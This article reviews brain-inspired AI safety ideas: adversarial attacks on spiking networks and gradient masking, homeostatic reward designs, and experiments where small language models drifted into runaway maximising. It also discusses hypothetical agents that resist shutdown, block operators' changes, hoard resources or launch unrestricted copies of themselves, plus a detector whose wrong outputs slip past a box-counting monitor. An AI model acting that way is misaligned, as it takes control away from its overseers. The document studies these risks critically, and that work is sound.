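Adversarially trained models are still much less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the adversarially trained models lose 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. They can also be fragile in other ways. In the ImageNet comparison by Dapello and colleagues, adversarial training made the network worse at recognising damaged photographs.

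A better architecture is therefore still worth looking for, and a brain-like one could be useful alongside adversarial training. Dapello and colleagues suggested combining the two. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did so and reported about 78% on CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues could not retest the networks behind that figure. A fair test would need to compare the combination with the same network given adversarial training alone.

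Discoveries in biology continue to suggest candidate defences. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) examines the direct electrical connections between cells in the retina. Spiking networks go further and change the signal itself to all-or-nothing pulses. Because these pulses have no useful slope for an attacker to follow, gradient masking is a danger from the outset, and a network can appear more robust than it is.

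## Spiking neural networks and the claim of inherent robustness

A unit in a spiking neural network sends a series of pulses over time, whereas a unit in an ordinary neural network passes on a number. Spiking networks are central to neuromorphic computing, which models computers on the brain. *Neuromorphic Photonics Circuits* credits Carver Mead with coining the word "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s. An ordinary computer has a separate processor and memory, but in a neuromorphic computer, artificial neurons and their connections both process and store information. The network's structure and settings are the program.

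The main attraction of spiking neural networks is low energy use. An ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In a spiking network, each input is either a pulse (1) or no pulse (0), so a neuromorphic chip only has to add the weight when a pulse arrives. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) puts the energy used by an addition at 0.9 picojoules on one older generation of chips, compared with 4.6 for a multiplication and an addition. Designers also hope to match the brain's robustness, according to *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*. The safety claim is that spiking networks resist adversarial examples because of how their neurons work.

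### How a spiking neuron works

Most of these networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has a voltage, the membrane potential V, which changes at each time step t:

V(t) = λV(t − 1) + Σ wᵢxᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ is 1 if input i sends a pulse and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that input. The leak factor λ is the share of the old voltage that remains. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and its voltage returns to zero.

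Suppose λ is 0.8, the threshold is 1, and the neuron has two inputs, A with a weight of 0.5 and B with a weight of 0.3.

| Step | Pulses arriving | Voltage left from the last step | New voltage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | A and B | 0.32 | 1.12 | 1, then reset |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0 |

Because of the leak, weak inputs may never make a neuron fire. If an input adds 0.2 at every step, the neuron fires on the fifth step without a leak, on the seventh with λ at 0.9, and never with λ at 0.8.

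### A stand-in for the missing slope

Training and most attacks need a usable gradient, and a pulse doesn't provide one. If the weight of A in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.43, the voltage at step 3 drops to about 1.01 and the neuron still fires. At 0.42, the voltage is 0.99 and the neuron doesn't fire. The output is constant on each side of the threshold and jumps between 0 and 1 at the threshold, so its slope is zero on both sides and undefined at the jump.

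Developers get round this with a surrogate gradient. The network still sends real pulses, but the gradient calculation treats each neuron's output as if it rose smoothly. One common formula for the slope is

g(x) = α / (2[1 + (παx/2)²])

where x is the voltage minus the threshold, and α sets how sharply the slope peaks there.

| Voltage | Slope with α = 2 | Slope with α = 10 | Slope with α = 100 |
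|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the threshold) | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.056 | 0.0056 |

A sharp curve is closer to the real jump, but its slope is almost zero away from the threshold. A flat curve nearly always gives an attacker a direction to follow, but that direction may be wrong. The problem is worse in deeper networks because the calculation multiplies the slopes of successive layers.

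Researchers have commonly attacked a spiking network with the same surrogate gradient they used to train it. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can give "a false sense of security". A surrogate that works well for training may be a poor guide to adversarial examples, which leads to gradient masking.

### The claim of inherent robustness

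In *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) compared three versions of each network. The first was an ordinary network. The second was that network converted into a spiking network with non-leaky neurons, using 2,500 time steps. The third was a converted network given leaky neurons and trained further with a surrogate gradient, using only 100 or 200 time steps.

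Both spiking versions received each image as random pulses. At every time step, the encoder compared each pixel's brightness with a new random number and sent a pulse if the brightness was higher, so brighter pixels produced more pulses.

The table gives accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack with the usual limit of 8 colour steps. The white-box attack used the target network's gradient. For the black-box tests, Sharmin and colleagues made the altered images with a separate ordinary network and showed the same images to all three versions.

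| Images and network | Attack | Ordinary | Converted | Trained with pulses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG5 | Black-box | 9.3% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG5 | White-box | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | Black-box | 41.5% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | White-box | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | Black-box | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | White-box | 8.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |

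The network trained with spikes did best in every black-box test, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points lower. An attacker with full access reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to less than 5%, which is worse than guessing. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network was more robust to such an attacker.

Sharmin and colleagues named two causes of the improvement, one of which was the coarse input. With fewer time steps, the pulses represent brightness less precisely, so a small change to a pixel is more likely to get lost. Cutting the number of time steps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under a one-step black-box attack by about 5 percentage points but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 88.9% to 87.5%.

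The other cause was the neuron itself. When an altered image passed through leaky neurons, the alteration shrank from 0.6 to 0.3, whereas the units of an ordinary network left it unchanged. The image also became coarser, so the neurons may have removed useful detail along with the alteration. Increasing the leak, by lowering λ to 0.95, raised accuracy under black-box attack by 3 to 6 points.

The converted network is a useful control because it also uses pulses, yet it was no more robust than the ordinary one. Sharmin and colleagues explain that the converted network's many time steps average out the coarseness of the input. Pulses alone were therefore not enough to make a network more robust, and an ordinary network can have coarse inputs too.

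Another experiment by Sharmin and colleagues suggests that the surrogate gradient was missing adversarial examples. They attacked a pulse-trained network with images made on a second network of the same kind, which ought to be a good substitute for the target, and accuracy was 17.0%. Images made on an ordinary network cut it to 9.7%. They limited their conclusion to gradient-based attacks on the types of network and image they had used, and called for more varied tests.

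### An attack that adapts to each neuron

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who themselves work on spiking networks at the Brain-inspired Cognitive AI Lab of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran a much harder test. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, they replaced the fixed surrogate with one that changes during the attack.

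Their method tracks the average distance between each neuron's voltage and its threshold, separately for every image and time step, and sets the sharpness α to a constant divided by that distance. With a typical constant of about 3.1, a neuron that stays 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of 31, and one that stays 1 away gets 3.1. A small correction makes the curves slightly flatter than this. Each curve is then about as sharp as it can be without its slope vanishing where the neuron operates.

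Their version of PGD also keeps some momentum from earlier steps, takes smaller steps for pixels whose gradient has been large, and caps each pixel's change at every step.

All the target networks had some form of adversarial training. The table shows the attack success rate, so a higher figure means a less robust network. The first two columns of results use Auto-PGD, a standard attack that adjusts its own step size. HART is an earlier method of estimating gradients in spiking networks. CIFAR10-DVS contains recordings of CIFAR-10 images made with a camera that registers changes in brightness.

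| Images and training | Training surrogate | HART | New surrogate and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 75.4% | 77.2% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with a penalty for dense gradients | 60.8% | 65.8% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 88.2% | 89.9% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, adversarial training | 36.1% | 35.4% | 49.1% |

Most of the increase came from the better gradient. In the first row, the new surrogate raised Auto-PGD's success rate from 75.4% to 84.1%, and the new attack added the rest. With the old surrogate, the new attack did no better than Auto-PGD, succeeding 75.1% of the time.

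The difference was greatest for a type of neuron that does not reset after firing. HART fooled these networks on fewer than 45% of CIFAR-10 images, which would have made them look fairly robust, but the new method fooled them on 98.6%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues concluded that the robustness of current spiking networks "has been significantly overestimated". Their own figures may still overstate it, because the main tests used 100 steps and the success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000.

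The random pulse coding that Sharmin and colleagues used was an exception. Against it, HART succeeded slightly more often than the new method, at 63.6% against 62.8%, and both were far below the 88.4% for the same design with direct input. Random coding may provide some protection, or the test may have been too weak. The attack ran for only 50 steps and averaged ten gradients at each step, while the attack that broke Ensemble everything everywhere averaged up to 100.

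These experiments show that earlier comparisons may have favoured spiking networks because the attacks on them were weaker. The experiments did not include an ordinary network, so they do not show that spiking networks are less robust than ordinary ones.

Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, found a similar problem with training methods designed to be more like the brain's. These methods send error signals back through fixed random connections, so attacks that follow the same signals are misdirected. Lin and Sengupta copied the trained weights into a network that calculated gradients in the usual way and attacked that network. The resulting altered images fooled the original network much more often, and Lin and Sengupta called its earlier resilience "largely an artifact of gradient obfuscation". Ordinary networks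 still lost more accuracy than spiking ones under this attack, but those comparisons used small networks and a one-step attack.

### Wrong detections instead of missing ones

Classifiers give one label to a whole image, but a self-driving car also has to locate objects. Kang and Baek attacked four spiking object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find. They used ten-step PGD to try to lower the detectors' confidence in all their boxes. Ordinary detectors usually lose most of their boxes under this kind of attack, which a safety monitor can detect from the count.

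Under attack, one spiking detector, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its bounding boxes, but nearly all of them became wrong. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and labelling objects correctly, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. YOLOv3-tiny, the closest ordinary detector, lost 99.6% of its boxes under the same attack. A monitor that counted boxes might catch YOLOv3-tiny's failure but miss EMS-YOLO's.

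The other three spiking detectors lost most of their boxes, as ordinary ones do, so this is not a general property of spiking networks. Only EMS-YOLO met all of Kang and Baek's conditions for running on a neuromorphic chip, but one example isn't enough to establish that this was the cause. The effect also depended on the attack. Under Auto-PGD with 100 steps, EMS-YOLO lost 89% of its boxes and its precision fell to 0.056, so the failure became almost as visible as in an ordinary detector.

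That limits the scientific claim more than it reduces the danger, because an attacker who wanted to avoid notice could choose the weaker attack. Kang and Baek argue that gradient masking does not explain the effect, partly because images made to fool other detectors had little effect on EMS-YOLO. When gradients are masked, such transferred attacks often work better than direct ones. Kang and Baek had not yet run the full AutoAttack suite.

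After 20 rounds of adversarial training, this detector's precision had fallen from 0.59 to 0.16 on ordinary images and had risen only from 0.05 to 0.08 under attack.

### Natural robustness and robustness from training

Some researchers still report that spiking networks are naturally robust. Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, tested an undefended spiking network on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 73.3% of ordinary images and 40.6% of images under a seven-step PGD attack.

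They attribute this to sparse gradients, in which many values are zero. To test this, they replaced a step in the network that keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image with one that takes the average. This made many of the zero values nonzero. Accuracy under attack fell to 33.3%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose to 75.3%.

The experiment supports a link between sparse gradients and the measured robustness, but gradient masking would produce the same pattern. Luu and Luu checked that the gradients had a stable overall size, but acknowledged that masking may have influenced their results and that such networks need to be tested with stronger attacks. Their attack used a fixed surrogate and seven steps, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues used an adaptive surrogate and 100 steps.

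In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked an undefended spiking network of another design, using only seven steps and the same limit on the size of the change. Its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 0.0%, which contradicts the claim that spiking is enough to make a network robust.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve robustness through training. They penalised voltages near the threshold, where a small disturbance can switch a pulse on or off, and added noise to the neurons.

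| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Their method alone | 88.8% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| Regularised adversarial training | 91.4% | 23.9% | 14.2% |
| Both together | 87.3% | 54.6% | 33.1% |

The method alone gave almost no protection once the attack had 40 steps. It helped much more when combined with adversarial training, but the surviving 33.1% needs a tougher test because moving voltages away from the threshold also shrinks the surrogate slope, much as Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated units flattened the gradient in ordinary networks. An attack that widens its surrogate curve for neurons far from the threshold, like the one by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, would help show how much of the improvement is real.

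Attacks that do not use gradients do not require choosing a surrogate. Schmolli and colleagues used one called Square Attack, which repeatedly alters an image and checks how the network's output changes. They ran it the same way on an ordinary network with adversarial training and on a spiking network made from it.

| Queries per image | Ordinary network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61.1% | 52.3% |
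| 1,000 | 51.6% | 46.5% |
| 5,000 | 32.7% | 36.3% |

The spiking network was less accurate than the ordinary network until the attacker had many attempts, at which point it was 3.6 points more accurate. This comparison is fairer than most, but the networks were not fully matched, because the spiking version received further adversarial training after the conversion. Much of its robustness also came from the ordinary network. When Schmolli and colleagues gave that network heavier adversarial training before converting it, the spiking version's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 26.1% to 40.0%. The narrower claim that spiking adds some robustness to a network that already has a good defence has been only partly tested.

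## Agents that seek balance instead of maximising

A classifier that no attack can fool may still serve a harmful goal, so some researchers have looked to biology for a safer kind of goal. Ashby's homeostat kept its variables near a set point by blind trial and error. An agent trained by homeostatic reinforcement learning has the same task, but it learns which actions earn rewards and can prepare for shortages. Advocates of this approach in AI safety hope such an agent will stop once it has enough.

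### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out to explain how animals learn to meet their needs. They made no claim about AI safety. Feedback models of the body explained why a hungry animal eats, but not how it learns where to find food. Models of reward learning explained the learning but took the rewards for granted. Keramati and Gutkin connected the two by defining drive as the distance between the body's state and its set points:

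D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Reward is the fall in drive that an outcome brings about:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Here hᵢ is the level of one variable, such as water, and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows with distance. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared deviations. Suppose food is at 8, water is at 4, and both set points are 10.

| Choice | Food | Water | Drive | Reward |
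|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 4 | 4 + 36 = 40 | – |
| One more unit of water | 8 | 5 | 4 + 25 = 29 | 11 |
| One more unit of food | 9 | 4 | 1 + 36 = 37 | 3 |

The homeostatic agent drinks rather than eats, but going from 10 units of water to 11 would raise its drive by 1, which is a punishment. An agent that maximised the sum of food and water would gain 1 from either, so it would have no reason to prefer water or ever to stop.

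The choice of n and m matters for safety. Keramati and Gutkin show that values with n > m > 1 fit animal behaviour best, partly because a pressing need then makes other rewards less attractive, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. Suppose a designer adds "harm to people" as a variable with a set point of zero, and uses n = 4 and m = 2. If the agent's energy is at its target, raising harm from 0 to 1 increases the drive by 1. If its energy is 6 units short, the same harm increases the drive by only 0.014, so an agent badly short of energy would hardly be deterred from doing harm. With n = 2 and m = 1, the increase is 1 in both cases, which makes these values safer here than the ones that best fit animal behaviour.

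A homeostatic agent is also still a maximiser. Reward learning normally uses a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of a reward for every step of delay. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent can increase its total reward only by reducing its later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when future rewards are discounted, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. Without discounting, the rewards and punishments along the way cancel out and the total depends only on the first and last drives, so an agent that nearly starved and then recovered would earn as much as one that had stayed well fed.

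Such an agent can act before a shortage begins. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received the same cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol that lowered their body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent also learned this response, because it reduced the total deviation from normal temperature.

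Another simulation bears on Ashby's problem that some trials are too dangerous to make. An agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time, without knowing which direction was better. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. It received a small punishment for an early step in the wrong direction, and learned to turn back before reaching dangerous territory. But this world had no sudden drops, which also defeated the homeostat.

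Keramati and Gutkin also suggest that animals learn from an estimate of how food will affect their bodies, based on its taste and smell. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. It also fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight into the stomach. Even with a moderate target, a homeostatic machine would have a similar weakness if its sensors could wrongly indicate that a need had been met. It could then act to produce that reading without meeting the need.

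### What the safety proposals promise

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued since 2017 that AI systems should have homeostatic goals. Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* proposes giving an agent several objectives, each with a target, and penalising the squared distance from each target. An agent told to make 100 paper clips would make about 100 and then stop, because making too many is penalised just like making too few. This goes further than asking a system not to try too hard, because the penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid excess.

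Squaring also discourages an agent from neglecting one need to perfect another. Two objectives that are each 3 units off target give a total penalty of 9 + 9 = 18, while one that is exactly on target and another that is 6 units off give 36. Pihlakas applies the same reasoning to safety measures, because an agent with an unlimited desire to be safe might use all its resources to check that it had done no harm. Pihlakas also mentions about 15 years of using such balanced objectives in software for planning staff schedules. That is evidence that the mathematics is practical, but it is a weak test of safety because a scheduling program has little opportunity to seize resources.

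Pihlakas also expects homeostatic agents to be easier to interrupt, because an agent that has met its targets has little left to gain by staying on. A pure maximiser loses future gains whenever someone switches it off.

In their 2019 article *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed machines that regulate their own bodies to keep themselves going, and suggested that such machines might come to care about what they do. In later work with Naoto Yoshida, Man describes a body as vulnerable if its condition affects its ability to look after itself. For example, a robot that slows down when its battery is low has more trouble reaching its charger. The hope for safety is that a machine that can be harmed will understand how others can be harmed and take care of them.

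These proposals conflict over shutdown. Pihlakas wants an agent that loses little when someone turns it off, but a machine with a vulnerable body may lose a great deal. Suppose its water level falls by one unit a day while it is off. After ten days, the squared deviations from its target add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 100 = 385. If the machine can predict this, and the missed days count towards its total, it has a reason to stay on. An agent that has just delivered 100 paper clips has no such reason. How easily an agent can be interrupted therefore depends on whether its needs keep growing while it is off, as those of living bodies do.

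### Why having enough may not be enough

The main objection is that an agent with a limited target can still have reason to put great effort into making sure it reaches that target. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that has to make a million paper clips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted. It therefore has a reason to count again, build better instruments and acquire more computers to check the result.

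Stuart Armstrong made a related argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer is an agent that accepts any result above some threshold. Armstrong argued that it has no objection to turning itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser would also clear the threshold. A homeostatic agent differs because it tries to avoid overshooting its target, but it can still value certainty that it has hit the target.

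A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose an agent is at its set point, but its only water supply has a 1% chance of failing each day, and a failure would reduce its reward by 100 units. The expected loss is 1 unit a day, so a perfectly reliable second supply would be worth up to 1 unit a day, even though the agent needs no more water. If every supply fails independently on 1% of days, each extra one is worth the following.

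| Supplies | Expected daily loss | Worth of the last one added, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 0.000099 |

If the agent loses 0.001 a day by maintaining a supply, it will build a third but not a fourth. If the loss falls to 0.00001, it will build the fourth too. By the same calculation, if there is a 1% chance each day that an operator will make a change that loses the agent 100, preventing the operator from doing so is worth up to 1 a day. Omohundro's instrumental goals therefore return in an agent that seeks only a fixed amount of anything.

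Keramati and Gutkin's agent prefers safe options, which makes this worse. Its penalty is the square of the deviation, so a steady deviation of 5 units gives a penalty of 25, while an even chance of 0 or 10 gives an average penalty of 50. This caution is welcome if the risk is to other people, but it also makes the agent willing to do more to protect itself.

A limit on effort may not solve the problem. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considered an AI that wants exactly 100 paper clips in a bin but finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It would not build a fortress around the bin, since that is a lot of work for a tiny increase in certainty. However, it might rent a server and run a copy of itself with the laziness removed from the code. This would take the original little effort, and the copy would then do the work.

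Pihlakas replied that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Launching a copy that ignored its maker's other objectives would damage those objectives. A well-built copy would have several objectives of its own and would recognise that each additional wall around the bin adds less protection. The 100 paper clips also do not have to stay in the bin forever, because the customer will presumably take them away and the job will then be finished.

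The reply about finished jobs is the strongest. A goal such as "deliver 100 paper clips by Friday" expires, so the agent has nothing left to guard after Friday. But this safeguard comes from the deadline rather than the set point, and a goal modelled on hunger or body temperature never expires. The reply about diminishing returns is also correct, as the table shows, but a very capable system may need so little effort to add protection that it keeps adding more. The reply about other objectives works only if those objectives include whatever the walls would damage.

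Even so, set points limit how much an agent can gain from extreme behaviour, which can reduce the incentive for it but doesn't remove it. In the water example, all possible precautions together are worth no more than 1 a day, so a plan would not be worthwhile if the agent stood to lose more than that, perhaps because people were likely to discover and punish it. An agent that wants as many paper clips as possible has no such limit on what it can gain by seizing resources.

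### Language models that lost their balance

In 2024, Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö published eight small simulated worlds to test how agents handle such goals. According to *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, the worlds illustrate problems such as consuming too much of something that has a set point, pursuing one objective at the expense of others and exhausting a shared resource.

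Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, then removed the maps and movement and presented language models with the numbers alone. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024 that are far behind the leading systems of late 2026. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, it received the current state and its reward as text, then chose how much to consume or harvest. There were four tasks:

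- keep one quantity near a target while random changes disturb it
- do the same with two independent quantities
- divide a limited harvest between two goods, each of which brings less extra reward the more the model already has
- harvest a resource that grows back without using it up

Both models usually managed the single target. With two targets, both often began well and then consumed far too much of one quantity, although the rewards penalised this. In the harvest task, they often stopped collecting one of the goods. These examples come from individual attempts.

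| Task | Model | What the model did | State after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then went on consuming one | 5 and 227 above target |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Consumed 5 more units of one quantity at nearly every step, reaching 325 | 3 and 10,978 above target |
| Two goods | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Began with a mixed harvest, then collected only the first good from step 11 | 1,076 of one and 154 of the other |
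| Two goods, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | Began with an equal split, then collected only the second good from step 6 | 125 of one and 1,105 of the other |

In the second example, the model kept correcting the other quantity while the first went out of control, so it had not simply become incoherent or forgotten how to respond to a deviation. The fourth example was less typical, because the hint improved results considerably. On the renewable resource, one model harvested too much, though it never exhausted the supply. The other let the resource grow to its maximum and then took less than it could have, often alternating needlessly between amounts.

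The first version of *BioBlue* does not give failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures began at different steps and affected different quantities. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, as they did, but they could also have counted the failed runs. The count matters because their descriptions of how often models fail differ. Pihlakas (2025) wrote in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* that models "occasionally" flip into one-sided maximising, while a later abstract of *BioBlue* says the failures emerge "reliably" after a period of competent behaviour.

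The cause is also uncertain. The models may have copied their own recent actions. A model that has chosen 15, 20 and 25 may choose 30 next because it fits the sequence, without trying to maximise anything. Or training may have left the models with a tendency to maximise when they were unsure what to do. Pihlakas proposed testing for copying by removing the message history. The current state contains all the information a model needs to choose the best action, so a model that still showed runaway behaviour without its history could not be continuing a sequence. *BioBlue* doesn't explain why the models did so much better with one target than with two, and copying doesn't account for it.

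These experiments test whether language models can behave homeostatically when asked. Neither model had a homeostatic architecture, so the experiments don't show whether such an architecture is safe. A few lines of ordinary code could have kept both quantities near their targets by consuming only what was missing. The results weaken the hope that a language model will respect a limit just because its instructions describe one. That is a reason to build the limit in, though the results are not evidence that doing so works.

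Pihlakas's safety claim is still untested. To test it, researchers could train two agents that are identical except that only one has set points in its reward function. They could then place both in a world where the agents can hoard supplies or disable an off switch, and measure how often they do. The world would need occasional shortages, since an agent with a guaranteed supply has no reason to hoard.

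### Whether vulnerable machines would care

Damasio is a co-author of the most detailed recent argument for vulnerable machines. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue as follows:

1. An agent with a physical body is part of the world it acts on. Damage can change its senses, its movements and even its way of making decisions, and some damage is permanent.
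2. To survive for a long time in an unpredictable world, it should keep as many options open as possible. The technical term is empowerment, meaning how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later.
3. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, so in the long run cooperation often pays better than conflict.
4. The agent has only partial control even of its own body, so the boundary between itself and others is not fixed. It may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, and protect their options along with its own.

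The second step abandons balance, because an agent that maximises its influence over the future can never have enough of it, unlike an agent that keeps its energy near a set point. Power-seeking would then become a central motive instead of an instrumental goal. The third step protects people only while they are useful to the machine, which is the weakness Hendrycks saw in reciprocity.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect a mortal agent to be cautious about anything irreversible, including the drastic gambles that would be most dangerous in a powerful AI. But the agent would learn to avoid losing its own options, and an action can be irreversible for people without taking any options from the machine. The agent would also have a strong reason to avoid permanent shutdown, the clearest irreversible loss it could suffer. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a drive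 to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They respond that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. They outline ways to simulate such agents but report no experiments of their own.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, had meanwhile tested whether homeostatic agents would help one another. In their simplest world, one agent controlled all the food. At each step it could eat, which restored its own energy, or pass the food to a partner that had no other supply. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of this agent:

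- an agent concerned only with its own energy
- one that could also observe the partner's energy
- one that could not observe it, but whose drive included half of the partner's drive
- one with both the observation and the shared drive

They trained each version 20 times. Only the two versions with the shared drive learned to keep both agents going. The other two rarely gave food away, as expected from the design of the world, because passing food never restored the giver's own energy.

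The result was similar in a larger world, where the agent had to fetch food and carry it to its partner. In one version, the agent worked out its partner's energy from an outward expression. The pair lasted an average of 356 steps with observation alone, 2,147 with the shared drive alone, and 2,625 with both. A partner that began at its set point and received no food would run out of energy after about 333 steps, so observation without a shared drive barely helped it.

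A third environment came closer to the mutual dependence that Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind. Both agents could move and collect food, but an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. Agents without a shared drive still did not learn to help, even though each might later need help itself.

That is only weak evidence against the argument from mutual dependence, because the agents were too short-sighted for it to apply. Each agent had an accident at most about once every 2,000 steps, and the learning method discounted rewards by 1% per step. A favour returned 2,000 steps later would have counted for about two billionths of its value. An agent that planned much further ahead might have had reason to keep its partner alive, but only while the partner was useful.

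Experiments have only partly tested the claim that vulnerability leads to care, and the results so far are unfavourable. Vulnerability gave the agents a reason to look after themselves, but they helped others only when the researchers added the partner's needs to their drive. None of these experiments made the same addition to an agent without a vulnerable body, so the body may have contributed nothing to the helpful behaviour. It is also the part of the design that gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown.

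### Whether brains work by set points

The biological case for these designs assumes that homeostasis makes living things behave moderately. Byrnes, who studies the brain's innate drives, thinks this overstates the role of set points. He agrees that the body contains many feedback loops but doubts that most work like a thermostat, with a target, a measurement and an error signal.

Hunger is one of his examples. A group of neurons in the hypothalamus becomes more active when an empty stomach releases a hormone, and less active in response to hormones from a full gut and from body fat. These neurons make an animal hungrier, and also increase its tolerance of pain and reduce the energy it spends on keeping warm. This is feedback, since eating changes the signals, but the system has no obvious set point and no part that clearly compares the body's state with one.

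Many pleasures fit the pattern even less well. Saying that laughing at a joke corrects a shortage of laughter, or that a beautiful view corrects a shortage of beautiful views, would only redescribe the pleasure. Some emotions also work against balance. An angry person often looks for more reasons to be angry, which is the opposite of what an error signal should produce.

Byrnes also denies that homeostatic needs such as hunger keep people from seeking power, since tyrants have them too. He imagines Joe, an ambitious man who learns that a mob boss will murder his children in exactly ten years. Joe still gets hungry and tired, but he now has every reason to accumulate money, befriend the police chief, stay alive and avoid anything that might weaken his determination. Byrnes thinks social and moral drives keep most people from pursuing power aggressively by making them want to fit in and follow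 norms.

Part of this objection is that many developers want AI systems capable of inventive long-term planning, which a goal like making a billion dollars requires. A homeostatic system is naturally suited to tasks such as keeping the right amount of stock in a warehouse, where both too much and too little are bad. If one company builds an agent that stops when it has enough, a competitor may earn more with one that keeps going.

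If Byrnes were right about the brain, people would owe their restraint mainly to social drives, so human moderation would not show that homeostatic machines would be moderate too. The argument that set points lower the stakes would still hold, because it doesn't depend on biology.

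## Copying the brain's innate reward system

Byrnes thinks social drives restrain most people. If so, a designer could try to copy those drives. Several proposals for safer AI are based on a model of the brain in which a large system learns about the world and a much smaller, mostly innate one produces desires.

Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the folded outer layer. Like an artificial network with random initial settings, it becomes useful only through learning. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits change little during life and act like the reward function of a learning agent.

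Adam Marblestone, a co-author of the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, explains the division between the brain's learning parts and its steering circuits in an essay for Asterisk. The learning parts have much the same structure in squirrels and people, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another because their steering circuits reward different things. Rewards for survival or having offspring would arrive too late for an animal to learn from them, so the circuits reward intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and company.

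Chen and Macosko note in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that deep structures such as the hypothalamus have the greatest variety of neurons, even though the cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons. This offers some support for the idea that the deep structures hold many specialised instructions while the cortex mostly repeats a general learning circuit.

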